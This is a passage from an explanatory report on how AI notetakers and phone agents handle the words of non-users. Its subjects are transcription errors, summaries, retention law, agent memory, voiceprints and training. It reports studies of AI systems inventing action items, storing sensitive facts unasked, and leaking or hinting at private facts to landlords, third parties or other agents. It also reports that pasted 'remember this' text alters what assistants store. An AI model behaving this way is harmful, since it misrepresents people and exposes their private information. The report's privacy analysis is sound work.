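The errors are also more common for some accents than for others. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English. It narrowed reliably over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it was wider again for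 the newest systems. Their explanation is that developers always test on mainstream American English but only sometimes on other accents, so a new release can become much worse for some speakers without failing the usual tests.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four commercial products on recordings from the Pacific Northwest. The mean error rate was 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American nation, and 23% for ChicanX speakers. Error rates varied at least as much between products. Amazon's system had a 13% error rate for the group it served worst, lower than Apple's 14% for the group it served best. The repair firm's choice of vendor may therefore affect Ana's transcript more than her accent does.

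No transcription product is yet reliable for people with a severe speech impairment. Dysarthria is a disorder of the muscles used in speech, which can result from a stroke, cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight people with the condition. For mild dysarthria, the leading services got only about 1–2% of words wrong. For severe dysarthria, every service got more than 51% wrong, even though the speakers wore head-mounted microphones, which should give a clearer signal than a phone line. A language model can still write a fluent summary of such a transcript, so an employee who reads only the summary won't know that more than half the words in the transcript were wrong.

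### Words under the wrong name

Meetings are harder to transcribe than phone calls because the software also has to work out who is speaking. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested five commercial set-ups on 129 office meetings, each recorded by a single device. People talked over each other for about 30% of the speech. The set-ups had word error rates of 30–39% when speaker labels were ignored, and 34–55% when words placed under the wrong speaker also counted as errors.

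The set-ups also had to recognise the same 12 people from one meeting to the next, but identified between 14 and 75. The company behind the study is developing a competing product, and the ordinary word error rate can penalise a reasonable transcript of overlapping speech. Still, these results are a much better guide to how a notetaker performs in a busy room than the 4.4% on standard tests.

Vispute and his co-authors point out that a missing word and a misattributed word do different kinds of damage. Dropping a sentence leaves the record incomplete, while putting it under the wrong name makes someone appear to have made a promise or admission they never made. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes how software may merge one person's short remark with another's longer turn, so that the summary credits the remark to the wrong person. If a junior employee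 interrupts her manager to say "I can't do that by Friday", the notes may attribute the remark to the manager.

This problem mostly doesn't arise in Ana's call, unless someone else in her flat speaks near the phone. If her sister calls out from the kitchen, "I'll be away next week," the transcript may well attribute that to Ana.

### What summaries and scores add

Summarizing a transcript doesn't always make its errors worse. According to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a language model can compensate for some mistakes in words and speaker labels and still produce a useful summary.

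But models also make mistakes of their own. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, a Microsoft study, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for questions a meeting assistant is likely to get wrong. They used it to test three assistants on transcripts of 20 meetings. The strongest gave an unfaithful or incomplete answer to 5.2% of the questions, and the weakest to 15.3%. These rates would be lower in ordinary use, because the system searched for questions likely to cause errors. In a comparison on five of the transcripts, the failure rate was 7.1% with the full search and 2.9% when the system picked the type of question at random. Newer models probably do better.

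The kinds of mistake are more informative than the rates. Overconfident paraphrase accounted for 27.3% of the failures, unjustified numbers for 16.9% and words attributed to the wrong speaker for 16.0%. The strongest assistant's distinctive failure was inventing action items. Changing "should be all right" to "confirmed" is an overconfident paraphrase, and it could count against Ana if the repairer finds the flat empty and the landlord wants her to pay for the wasted visit.

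A model may also fill a gap with a guess about the person. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which classifies errors in dialogue summaries, has a category for unsupported assumptions about a speaker's gender, race or other identity. *FECT* (2025), on the automated analysis of contact-centre calls, gives an example in which a model had to state why a customer had called. The conversation contained only a voicemail, but the model answered that the customer had called about the management system. Compulsory fields encourage such guesses, and the deployer can reduce them by allowing "not stated" as an answer.

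*FECT* also breaks a short note, "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery", into four claims: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery was the reason. A reviewer can check the first two against other records. But Ana may sound annoyed because she has a cold or the line is bad, and a label such as "mood: anxious" doesn't include the evidence behind it. A predicted likelihood of buying is even harder to dispute, because it can't be tested if nobody tries to sell her anything.

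### What an error costs someone who never sees it

An account holder who notices a mistake in a summary can correct it, but Ana doesn't know the summary exists. If the firm labels her "difficult" and puts her at the back of the queue for the next repair, she will notice only that the wait is long. The firm won't notice the mistake either, since it has no reason to compare her record with the call.

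Errors matter more in social work, where the notes can affect what help a person gets. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) discusses a study of AI transcription tools in social work by her organisation, the Ada Lovelace Institute. She thinks the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the notes properly. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers, reports the researchers' concern that employers and policymakers leave staff to deal with these risks on their own. A social worker who misses an error may face professional or legal consequences, and the client may be refused support because of something they never said.

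A summary can also mislead without containing a false sentence. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports on research in which AI-generated case notes used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. The models were also more likely to omit women's similar needs or describe them in milder terms. A client who read her own notes might find nothing to correct, because she would have to compare them with a man's to see the difference.

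### Notes as evidence against the speaker

Suppose Ana tells the agent, "I may have turned the tap too hard", and the summary reads "Tenant broke the tap." Her landlord could use that to charge her for the repair. The audio would show that she was only guessing, but if the vendor has deleted it, the summary is the only account left.

A court might not accept the record. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026) cites *Dixon v. Royal Live Oaks Academy of the Arts*, in which a South Carolina federal court declined in 2024 to consider automatically generated transcripts because they contained errors. California law also generally keeps recordings that violate section 632 out of court. But a landlord can deduct money from a deposit, and an employer can discipline someone over meeting notes, without a judge reviewing the evidence. The tenant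 or employee then has to start a dispute before these protections can help.

Accurate notes can also cause problems. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and these now include AI notes. ABC News raises the concern that meeting notes could preserve remarks that later look incriminating. It also reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a criminal defendant to give prosecutors documents he had created for his lawyers, because he had already shared them with a third party, Anthropic's Claude. That defendant chose to use Claude, but a person whose lawyer or colleague brings a notetaker to a confidential meeting could run a similar risk without having chosen the tool.

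Keeping the audio so that people can check the notes also preserves everything else said on the call. For routine calls, it is better to delete an unchecked summary no later than its recording. The firm can keep the few facts it needs and text them to Ana: "Repair booked for Tuesday at four. Reply if this is wrong." She then has her own copy and can correct a mistake before the appointment.

### What remains after the audio is gone

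*Enregistrement des appels*, a help page from the French phone system vendor Ringover, explains that when a recording is deleted, by hand or at the end of its retention period, it disappears from Ringover's servers and the company can't recover it. But this doesn't delete the call summary, which may already be in the firm's CRM database, an email to the dispatcher, a calendar entry and the job sheet on the repairer's phone.

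Amazon's voice assistant Alexa saved what people said as both audio and text. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, Amazon told users they could delete their voice recordings, but it kept the transcripts elsewhere and could use them for product development. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle this and other allegations, including that it had kept children's recordings indefinitely. When companies delete data, the FTC advises them to delete the copies in backups and separate databases too.

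The text survived even though Alexa's users had accounts and a delete button, neither of which Ana has. A firm can truthfully say "we delete recordings after 30 days" and still keep everything in the recording that could embarrass her, so she would do better to ask how long it keeps anything derived from the call.

### When a repair call becomes a sales lead

The firm's sales staff may use the same CRM database that holds Ana's appointment. If the software creates a record for every unknown number and marks it "lead", the firm has started treating her as a possible customer without anyone deciding to. In the EU, as explained above, the firm would need her consent before its agent could phone her with an offer.

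In the US, whether a firm may make sales calls to a person depends partly on what that person has asked for. The national Do Not Call registry blocks most sales calls to people who have signed up, with an exception for existing business relationships. The *Telemarketing Sales Rule* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations) allows sales calls for 540 days after a purchase and 90 days after an inquiry. Ana has probably made neither, because the landlord bought the repair and the firm phoned her. If she asks whether the firm also installs air conditioners, the 90 days arguably begin.

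A summary can therefore have legal effects. Suppose the agent mentions air conditioners and Ana politely says "maybe one day". If the model records this as "asked about air conditioning", a salesperson may believe that the firm has 90 days to call her. The firm should rely only on a question she actually asked, and keep the sentence in which she asked it. The exception probably wouldn't allow the agent itself to call her, since a sales call in an artificial voice generally needs written consent.

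### Periods set by regulators and statutes

The GDPR sets no retention periods, but France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, has published benchmarks. Companies may keep recordings made to train staff for up to six months, according to LégiSocial, a French employment law site. *Recording Professional Phone Calls*, from the call software vendor Leexi, describes the CNIL's limit in similar terms. The CNIL allows companies to keep notes that analyse the calls for a year, so even a strict regulator accepts that the text may be kept longer than the audio.

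A firm that wants to keep call recordings longer "in case of a dispute" must show that it needs them. Aphaia's *Recorded telephone conversations for the establishment of a contract* explains the CNIL's view that a recording must be necessary to prove that a contract exists. When someone phones a consumer to sell her something, she is bound only once she has signed and accepted the offer in a durable form, so the recording isn't needed as proof. LégiSocial gives a retention period of five years for banking, where a recording may be the main evidence of an order.

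For marketing, the CNIL recommends that companies keep former customers' data no longer than three years after the relationship ends. It applied this standard to Cosmospace, which sells psychic readings by phone and had kept customers' data for six years to send them offers. For people who never bought anything, the three years run from when the company collected the data or the person last contacted it. Ana's "maybe one day" shouldn't start the three-year period, because she was answering the agent.

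In the United States, the FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024) requires companies to keep most records of sales calls for five years, up from two. Sellers and telemarketers must keep the phone numbers involved, the date, time, length and outcome of the call, and the script. The FTC wanted these records because phone companies had often discarded their own before the agency could trace an illegal call. The FTC says the whole rule, including the record-keeping, covers calls that use AI.

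| Rule | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CNIL | Recordings for staff training | At most six months |
| CNIL | Notes analysing such calls | At most one year |
| CNIL | Former customers' data, for marketing | At most three years |
| FTC | Most records of sales calls | At least five years |

The first three are upper limits and the fourth is a minimum. The American rule mainly requires a company to keep details about the call, not everything anyone says. But when a telemarketer asks for consent aloud, the company generally has to keep a recording of the request and the answer. The rule also forbids using lists created for these records for any other purpose, including marketing. A call to arrange a repair that the landlord has already ordered is probably not telemarketing, so the firm can't cite the five-year minimum as a reason to keep Ana's call.

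### A retention schedule for Ana's call

The schedule below is for a firm that is in the EU, has not asked Ana for consent to anything optional, and reviews a small sample of calls for quality.

| Record | Delete | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and transcript | The day after the visit, or after 30 days if the call is in the quality sample | Until then, someone may have to check the time or the code; reviewers need a few weeks |
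| The part Ana asked the firm not to write down | As soon as the vendor can remove it | Neither the repair nor the review depends on it |
| Summary | With the audio | Nobody could check it afterwards |
| Ana's name and number | 30 days after the repair | The repairer may have to come back |
| Door code | When the repairer closes the job | It has no further use and could let a stranger in |
| Date and address of the job | With the invoice, when tax law allows | Proof that the firm did the work; Ana's name isn't necessary |
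| Pregnancy, neighbour's absence | Never enter them in the record | The visit doesn't depend on them |
| Mood, likelihood of buying | Never create them | The firm doesn't need them for a repair |

If the repair requires a second visit, the firm can keep the door code until that job is closed. If Ana complains or the repairer damages something, the firm can save the relevant part of the call before its deletion date. The schedule only works if the database attaches an expiry date to each field and expired data is also deleted from the vendor's systems, the calendar and the repairer's phone. A large "notes" field makes this nearly impossible, because it puts the door code and the appointment in the same paragraph.

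### The case for keeping more

A manager at the firm could object that the schedule deletes useful information that is cheap to store. A complaint may arrive eight months later, when the firm could have settled it quickly with the recording. The next repair would go faster if the agent already had the door code, and Ana might be grateful not to explain everything again. With a few years of calls, the firm could also learn which boilers fail most often or which questions confuse tenants.

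Most of this doesn't require keeping Ana's call. The firm can count boiler failures without names or transcripts. The text message confirming the appointment is better evidence than a recording that only the firm can play. The agent can ask for the door code again in ten seconds, and the old one may have changed. It can also ask Ana whether she would like the firm to keep any details for next time.

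Keeping more information also increases security and legal risks. Each door code in the database makes a data breach at the firm's vendor more serious. Bloomberg Government warns that letting AI vendors keep rights to use meeting data can increase a company's liability and its future obligations to produce documents.

The manager's best argument for keeping the recordings is that some complaints arrive late. A firm that follows this schedule will occasionally lose a dispute it would have won with the recording. But it would have to keep thousands of tenants' calls to avoid that rare loss, and the tenants would bear most of the risk. A firm that arranges repairs can usually absorb the cost of one disputed visit.

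## What an agent remembers from one conversation to the next

An agent's software stores facts or summaries from one conversation and gives them to the model in a later one, possibly with a different person. A customer record affects Ana only when an employee opens it, but an agent with memory could tell the next caller about Ana's pregnancy without anyone at the repair firm deciding that it should.

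### How agent memory works

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They describe a cycle in which an agent writes, organises, retrieves, uses and eventually forgets what it has stored. Researchers have worked more on storing and retrieving than on controlling or deleting. For Ana's call, a typical system would go through these steps:

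1. A model reads the conversation and picks out facts that might be useful later, such as "tenant is pregnant" or "neighbour is away".
2. The model decides which facts to store. ChatGPT's model does this by calling a separate tool, named "bio", which saves the entry.
3. The software compares the new entry with older ones, and adds it, merges it with one of them or replaces one. Three facts about Ana might become "Flat 3: tenant pregnant, home most days, neighbour away".
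4. In a later conversation, the software searches for entries that resemble what the person is saying.
5. It adds the best matches to the model's prompt as text.

For the search, the software usually turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|). It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The question "When is someone in at the flat?" would score high against "tenant is home most days". But the formula compares only what the sentences are about, so the software must check separately whether the person asking is allowed to know the answer.

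Some assistants receive all their stored memories before the conversation, without a search. Developers often do this because models can now read very long prompts, according to *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025). The paper reproduces a September 2025 OpenAI template with the instruction that the memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". The model then has to select the facts that belong in the reply.

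Agents can also form memories in the background. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of "dreaming", a process that draws on many conversations to write up what ChatGPT remembers. A memory formed this way may be hard to trace back to the remark it came from.

### How Ana's facts could reach someone else

A chat assistant's memory normally belongs to one account. Ana has no account with the repair firm or its vendor, so the system has to file what she said under something else. The vendor's design determines what that is, and each option leaks information in a different way.

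| Where the system files Ana's facts | Who might hear them later |
|---|---|
| The landlord's account | The landlord, when asking about the flat |
| The flat's address | The next tenant, when reporting a leak |
| Ana's phone number | Anyone who shares her phone or later gets the number |
| One memory for the whole firm | Any caller whose question resembles her remarks |

The landlord's account is a natural choice, because the landlord ordered the repair and is already in the firm's database. Suppose the landlord phones in the autumn to ask whether a plumber could get into the flat on weekday mornings. The search finds the merged entry, and the agent replies that mornings are fine because the tenant is pregnant and home most days. A login check would not prevent this leak, because the landlord is entitled to use the account. The mistake was filing Ana's words under the landlord's name months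 earlier.

Ding and colleagues warn that private memories can leak from one user to another if the system does not limit who may use them. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) likewise describes an agent storing data in one session and revealing it to a different user in another. Ana is more exposed than the users in these examples because she has no stored user memory for the system to keep separate.

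### What assistants store on their own

Most of the evidence comes from chat assistants and concerns their users. Researchers can ask users to donate their data or create test accounts, but someone in Ana's position has no account history to donate.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people who had requested their data under the GDPR and donated it. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found one before only 84 of the entries. ChatGPT had created the other 96% or so without a detectable request. The search would have missed requests phrased differently, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

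About 28% of the entries contained personal data, and 7% contained especially sensitive kinds, such as health data. These shares are rough because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and it agreed with the researchers' labels only 74% of the time on a sample. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks, yet 35% of the participants had health information in memory.

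Zaman and Hoque found a similar pattern in data from 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT saved more than 95% of the memory entries without an explicit request, and some recorded a passing symptom as a lasting trait. "Tenant is pregnant" has the same flaw, because it will be false within months. Both studies measured a risk to users, who can at least view their stored memories in settings.

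A landlord could also give an assistant Ana's words by pasting in an email from her. In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou tested something similar for *FORGETMENOT* (2026). They created accounts for two invented people on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, and disclosed about 83 facts per person. In one version the account holder mentioned the facts while chatting, and in another they pasted in text, supposedly from an email or document, that contained phrases such as "remember this".

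The pasted text increased storage in four of the five assistants. Copilot went from storing 40% of the facts to 65%, and Claude from 31% to 47%. The text contained only the account holder's own details, so this test also measured harm to users. But the result suggests that an assistant can mistake a phrase in someone's email for an instruction to store information. If Ana wrote to her landlord, "Please remember that I'm pregnant and can't be near solvents", the landlord's assistant might save it.

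Jarin and colleagues also found that asking the assistants directly revealed about 20 percentage points more of the facts than their memory pages showed. So a considerate landlord who checked the memory page for Ana's details might not find them all.

### Tests of what agents disclose

A stored fact does the most damage when it reaches the wrong person. *CIMemories* tests for this with Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave eight models the memories of 10 invented users, with about 147 facts each. The models then wrote messages to recipients such as a bank, an employer or a landlord. GPT-5 had already labeled which facts each message needed and which it should leave out. It labeled them from the viewpoints of people with three different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the unanimous labels.

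A fact counted as leaked if it appeared where it didn't belong even once across about 46 tasks with five replies each. By this strict measure, the models leaked between 14.8% of the facts (GPT-4o) and 69.1% (Qwen-3 32B). GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also left out more than half of the facts the recipients needed. In one example, a model asked to negotiate a lease told the landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended.

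GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five replies per task, the figure rose to 25.1%. If a fact has a probability *p* of leaking in one reply, its chance of leaking in at least one of *n* independent replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A fact with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking per call would have an 18% chance of leaking at least once in 200 calls. A phone agent that makes thousands of calls therefore needs a much lower error rate than a person's private assistant.

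All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leaked facts belonged to users. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that many of the dataset's memories make sense only together and that the released version lacks many of the labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) uses the same benchmark to show that training a model to be more helpful can make it worse at judging which memories to share, so a vendor that trains a receptionist agent this way may make it less discreet.

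Newer models are much less likely to state a secret outright. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5, Gemini-3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Muse-Spark-1.3. The models answered routine messages about travel, meals and meetings for invented users whose stored memories pointed to a sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy or money trouble. Another model, playing the recipient of the reply, guessed what the fact was from the message and the reply alone.

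In *InferPriv*, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the sensitive fact in less than 1% of cases when instructed to protect privacy. But the recipient could still guess it within three tries in 16.2% to 25.2% of cases, after the researchers subtracted lucky guesses. Muse-Spark-1.3 did worst, naming the fact in 14.7% of cases and letting the recipient guess it in 37.4%. Each case covered five replies, so the rates for a single reply would be lower. Requests for fully cooked food, alcohol-free drinks or a seat near a toilet revealed a pregnancy. A repair agent that asked a subcontractor to bring solvent-free glue and not let the tenant lift anything would give a similar hint. The secrets again belonged to users, and the recipient was a model, which may guess better or worse than a person.

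Jarin and colleagues showed that a commercial product, Gemini, could also leak stored facts to outsiders. In 31.9% of attempts, it included these facts in emails to another person, even though they did not appear in the conversation that led to the email. The prompts were meant to provoke leaks, so the rate doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The facts were again about the account holder.

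The repair firm's agent might also pass the job to a subcontractor's agent, with no human in between. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested whether models are less careful when the recipient is an AI agent. The study gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large confidential records and asked for information from those records in 222 scenarios. In plain text, the models leaked personal data in 83.3% of cases when the recipient was human and in 94.8% when it was an AI agent. Both rates are high because many scenarios put pressure on the models to share the data. A test with less pressure produced leaks in 12% of cases.

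The gap nearly vanished when the models had to reply in JSON, a structured data format. A follow-up test did not confirm the effect for Llama. For GPT-4o, describing the recipient as a human engineer had almost as much effect as describing it as an agent, so the technical setting may matter more than who receives the data. This study comes closest to measuring harm to non-users, because the records were about patients, clients and employees who were not talking to the model. But the records were invented, and they were already in the prompt, so the study did not test memory. All four models are also old.

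### Voiceprints

A notetaker or phone agent can also recognize a person by her voiceprint, a vector that software computes from her speech to reflect her voice rather than her words. The software compares the voiceprint with stored ones, much as a memory search compares sentences, and treats two as the same person's if they are similar enough. Ana could call from a friend's phone without giving her name, and the agent could still retrieve everything filed under her voice. If the data leaks, she can't change her voice the way her landlord can change the door code.

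Software can use temporary voiceprints to label people "speaker 1" and "speaker 2" in a meeting, then delete the voiceprints. It has to keep them only to recognise the same people next time.

The best-known law on this subject is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. It covers voiceprints along with fingerprints, eye scans, and scans of the hand or face, as Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains. Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing that it is collecting one, why, and for how long. It must also get a written release, which since 2024 can be signed electronically. Telling a caller aloud that the call is recorded would not meet these requirements.

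The company must also publish a retention policy and destroy the voiceprint once it has served its original purpose, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly.

The deadline is hard to apply to non-users. If Ana lived in Illinois and attended one meeting with a notetaker, that meeting would probably be her last interaction with the vendor, if it counted as an interaction at all. If the tool recognised her at another meeting two years later, the vendor could argue that the three years had started again. By that reasoning, someone who meets the same client every month might never reach the deadline. But if the vendor made the voiceprint only to label one transcript, that purpose ended when the transcript was finished, so the vendor should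 have deleted the voiceprint then.

Katelin Cruz sued Fireflies as a non-user. According to her *Class Action Complaint* (2025), she attended an online meeting hosted by an Illinois non-profit on 18 November 2025, where another participant turned on Fireflies using the organisation's account. She says she had no account, never accepted the terms and never gave written consent (Workplace Privacy Report, *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*, 2026). She also says Fireflies never told her in writing that it was collecting biometric data or how long it would keep them, and published no proper deletion policy (Fisher Phillips, *AI Meeting Tools Are the Latest Target of Illinois BIPA Class Actions*).

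Cruz infers that Fireflies made a voiceprint because the tool distinguished her voice and attached her name to what she said. Fireflies could answer that telling speakers apart is not the same as identifying them. The complaint also cites the product's "speaker recognition" feature, according to National Law Review's *Illinois BIPA Suit Targets AI Note‑Takers* (2026). That feature is better evidence of a voiceprint if it recognises people from one meeting to the next.

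*Delgado v. Meta Platforms* may help settle what counts as a voiceprint. According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, a federal judge in California refused to rule for Meta before trial because the parties still disputed whether the company had obtained the plaintiff's recordings in a way that could identify her. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg concludes that a company runs a legal risk if it could use voice data to identify people, even if it never does. This resembles the capability test in California wiretap law and has the same weakness, because almost any clear recording could later be turned into a voiceprint.

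Ethan Fricker filed a second suit against Fireflies in March 2026 (Top Class Actions, 2026). In September, a suit accused Zoom of collecting and sharing meeting participants' voiceprints through its AI Companion (Richards, 2026, *Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent*). A court has already refused to dismiss the Illinois claim against Otter. The case closest to Ana's call is an August lawsuit in which customers accuse Walmart of making voiceprints from their phone calls (Kimery, 2026, *Walmart sued over alleged voiceprint collection from customer calls*). None of these suits has yet established what the companies stored.

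Asking each participant to opt in does not fully solve the problem. To recognise a colleague who has signed a release, the software has to compare every voice in the meeting, including Ana's, with his. A notetaker can often avoid this by using the names the meeting platform attaches to each participant's audio. A phone agent needs voiceprints even less, because it usually has the caller's number.

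### Storing by person and purpose

The best way to protect Ana's facts is to keep them out of the prompt when the agent is talking to someone else, because a model can't hint at something it never received. Telling the model to be discreet protects them less well. In *CIMemories*, stricter instructions also made the messages less useful, and in *InferPriv*, models that no longer named a condition still hinted at it.

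Each memory entry needs labels for who said it, whom it is about, what it is for and who may receive it, so that the software can check them before it searches. "Tenant is pregnant" could carry the labels "said by Ana, about Ana, for this repair, repairer only", provided she has agreed to the firm storing it at all. When the landlord calls, the search would skip the entry, however similar it is to the landlord's question. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) both address tying a memory to the people who may receive it.

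The labels also have to carry over when the software merges entries. If it combines a fact only the repairer may see with one the landlord may see, the new entry should follow the stricter rule. Computer scientists call this information-flow control. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend it over the other advanced safeguards they compared, because it alone covered both inferences across a session and leaks from combining data.

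Sorting memories by topic is easier. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues) studies ways to divide the same memories into domains without changing the model. This could stop a question about plumbing from bringing up health information. But a folder labelled "health" doesn't separate Ana's health information from the landlord's. Dividing memories can also remove context. If "she is home most days" is separated from the entry that says who "she" is, the agent may think it refers to the landlord.

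### Expiry dates and filters

An expiry date limits the damage if the labels are wrong. Ding and colleagues warn that an old memory can override newer evidence when nothing marks it as out of date. If an agent asks Ana about the baby a year later, she may have lost the pregnancy. The firm can use the dates in its retention schedule for memory entries too. A merged entry should take the earliest expiry date of any fact in it. Otherwise, the agent could keep the door code after the repair is finished because it's in the same sentence as the flat's address.

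A filter can also stop a fact from being stored. OpenAI's rule against remembering sensitive information without being asked is one example, but the health entries that Dash and colleagues found show how much can get past it. Jarin and colleagues found that the assistants were better at withholding identifiers, such as passport numbers, than health conditions or upsetting life events. The latter are harder to detect because they have no fixed format.

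The repair firm has an easier task than the developer of a general assistant, because it knows what its calls are for. It can list the few kinds of fact that memory may hold and reject everything else, so it doesn't have to recognise every sensitive remark. Dash and colleagues propose a tool that warns users when a message might create a sensitive memory and suggests another wording. That could help someone typing to ChatGPT, but Ana is speaking on the phone, so the tool can't check her words before she says them.

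For most businesses, the best default is for the agent to remember nothing about people without accounts. Ana's appointment can go into the booking system with a deletion date, and her next call can start afresh. The firm loses little, since a caller can usually explain what she needs in a sentence or two. If Ana asks the firm never to phone her again, though, it has to add her number automatically to a do-not-call list and keep it there, or the agent will call her again by mistake.

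### When a caller wants the agent to remember

An agent that forgot everyone would also inconvenience some callers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about memory in AI assistants. The interviewees liked not having to repeat themselves, but also wanted to approve memories as the system creates them and limit what the system uses them for. They were young users talking about their own assistants, so the study is only indirect evidence about callers like Ana.

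The case for remembering is much stronger when a caller has an access or safety need. Without memory, a caller whose impaired speech the software can't transcribe may have to struggle with the agent on every call before it transfers her to a person. A tenant who is hard of hearing may need text messages instead of calls. Someone who has left a violent partner may need the firm never to confirm her address on the phone, and forgetting that could put her in danger.

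The agent can ask, "Would you like us to put you straight through to a person next time?" If she says yes, it can store that instruction without the diagnosis. The instruction may still let others guess the reason, so only the system that routes calls should have access to it. In the EU, the firm should treat the instruction as health data and get her explicit consent.

This kind of entry also needs a different expiry rule. If the firm deletes it after a year without asking her, the caller will again have to explain herself to a machine that can't understand her. Texting her to ask whether the instruction is still right would be better. The firm can look up the instruction by her phone number, without keeping a voiceprint or anything else she said.

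## Training models on what non-users said

A memory entry about Ana is a piece of text that someone can find and delete, but training on her call leaves no such entry. The vendor's software runs her recording or transcript through a model, measures the error in the model's prediction, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that error. Because her call and every other call can each change millions of parameters slightly, nobody can later identify which part of the model came from hers.

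### Four ways to use a recording

A vendor that uses calls to "improve its services" may be doing any of four things.

Correcting speech recognition involves cutting the audio into short clips and pairing each with the right text. A clip in which the software misheard a digit of Ana's door code is useful for this. The model learns which sounds make which words, so her pregnancy is irrelevant.

To get the correct text for training, an employee or contractor often listens to the call and fixes the transcript. A vendor can also review calls to check quality without training a model on them.

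In fine-tuning, the vendor uses its own calls to train an existing language model further, so that the model learns how tenants describe a leak or when to ask about access. The dataset is fairly small, and the training software may go through it several times.

A general model learns from far more data, and Ana's call would be a tiny fraction of it. But the model may answer questions from hundreds of millions of people.

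| Use | What the vendor copies | Who sees or hears it | Could someone recover Ana's words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting speech recognition | Short clips with their text | Often a transcriber | Rarely from the model, though researchers have recovered names |
| Human review | The recording or transcript | Employees or contractors | Yes, from the reviewers' copy |
| Fine-tuning the vendor's model | Whole transcripts | Engineers, in samples | Possibly, especially details that recur |
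| Training a general model | Transcripts among a mass of other text | Hardly anyone | Unlikely for one call, but many people can try |

The vendor has the training files no matter what the model retains, and a thief could read them directly. Copies that human reviewers have seen can last especially long. Google kept reviewed Gemini conversations for up to three years, even if the user deleted them, according to Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*.

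### What "de-identified" means

Companies often answer these worries by saying they de-identify the data first. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) defines this as altering records so that nobody can tie them to the people they describe, and points out that the purpose is legal rather than technical. The law regulates data that identify a person, so a company has a reason to argue that its data don't identify anyone.

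Laws set different tests for when data no longer identify a person. American health privacy rules let a clinic either remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and voiceprints, or have an expert certify that the risk of identifying someone is very small. California requires that nobody can reasonably link the information to a particular person, and that the company publicly commit not to try to do so. Under the GDPR, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use.

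Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, the same data can also be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, as Chatzitheodorou (2026) explains in *It's all 'relative'*. If the vendor replaces Ana's name with "caller 8213" but keeps a call log with her phone number, it can still identify her. A model supplier that receives only the transcript may not be able to.

The Council of the EU wants to put a similar rule into the GDPR. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council's draft Article 25a would treat pseudonymised data as non-personal for a third party that can't identify the people in it. A processor would still be subject to the GDPR, but a supplier that trained its own model on pseudonymised transcripts could argue that it holds no personal data about Ana. If that were accepted, there would be no processing of her personal data for her to object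 to.

Voice recordings are difficult to de-identify because the voice itself identifies the speaker. Software can convert Ana's voice into another, but this may also remove the accent and rhythm that made the recording useful for speech recognition. An attacker with the same software can also convert known voices and look for one that matches Ana's converted voice.

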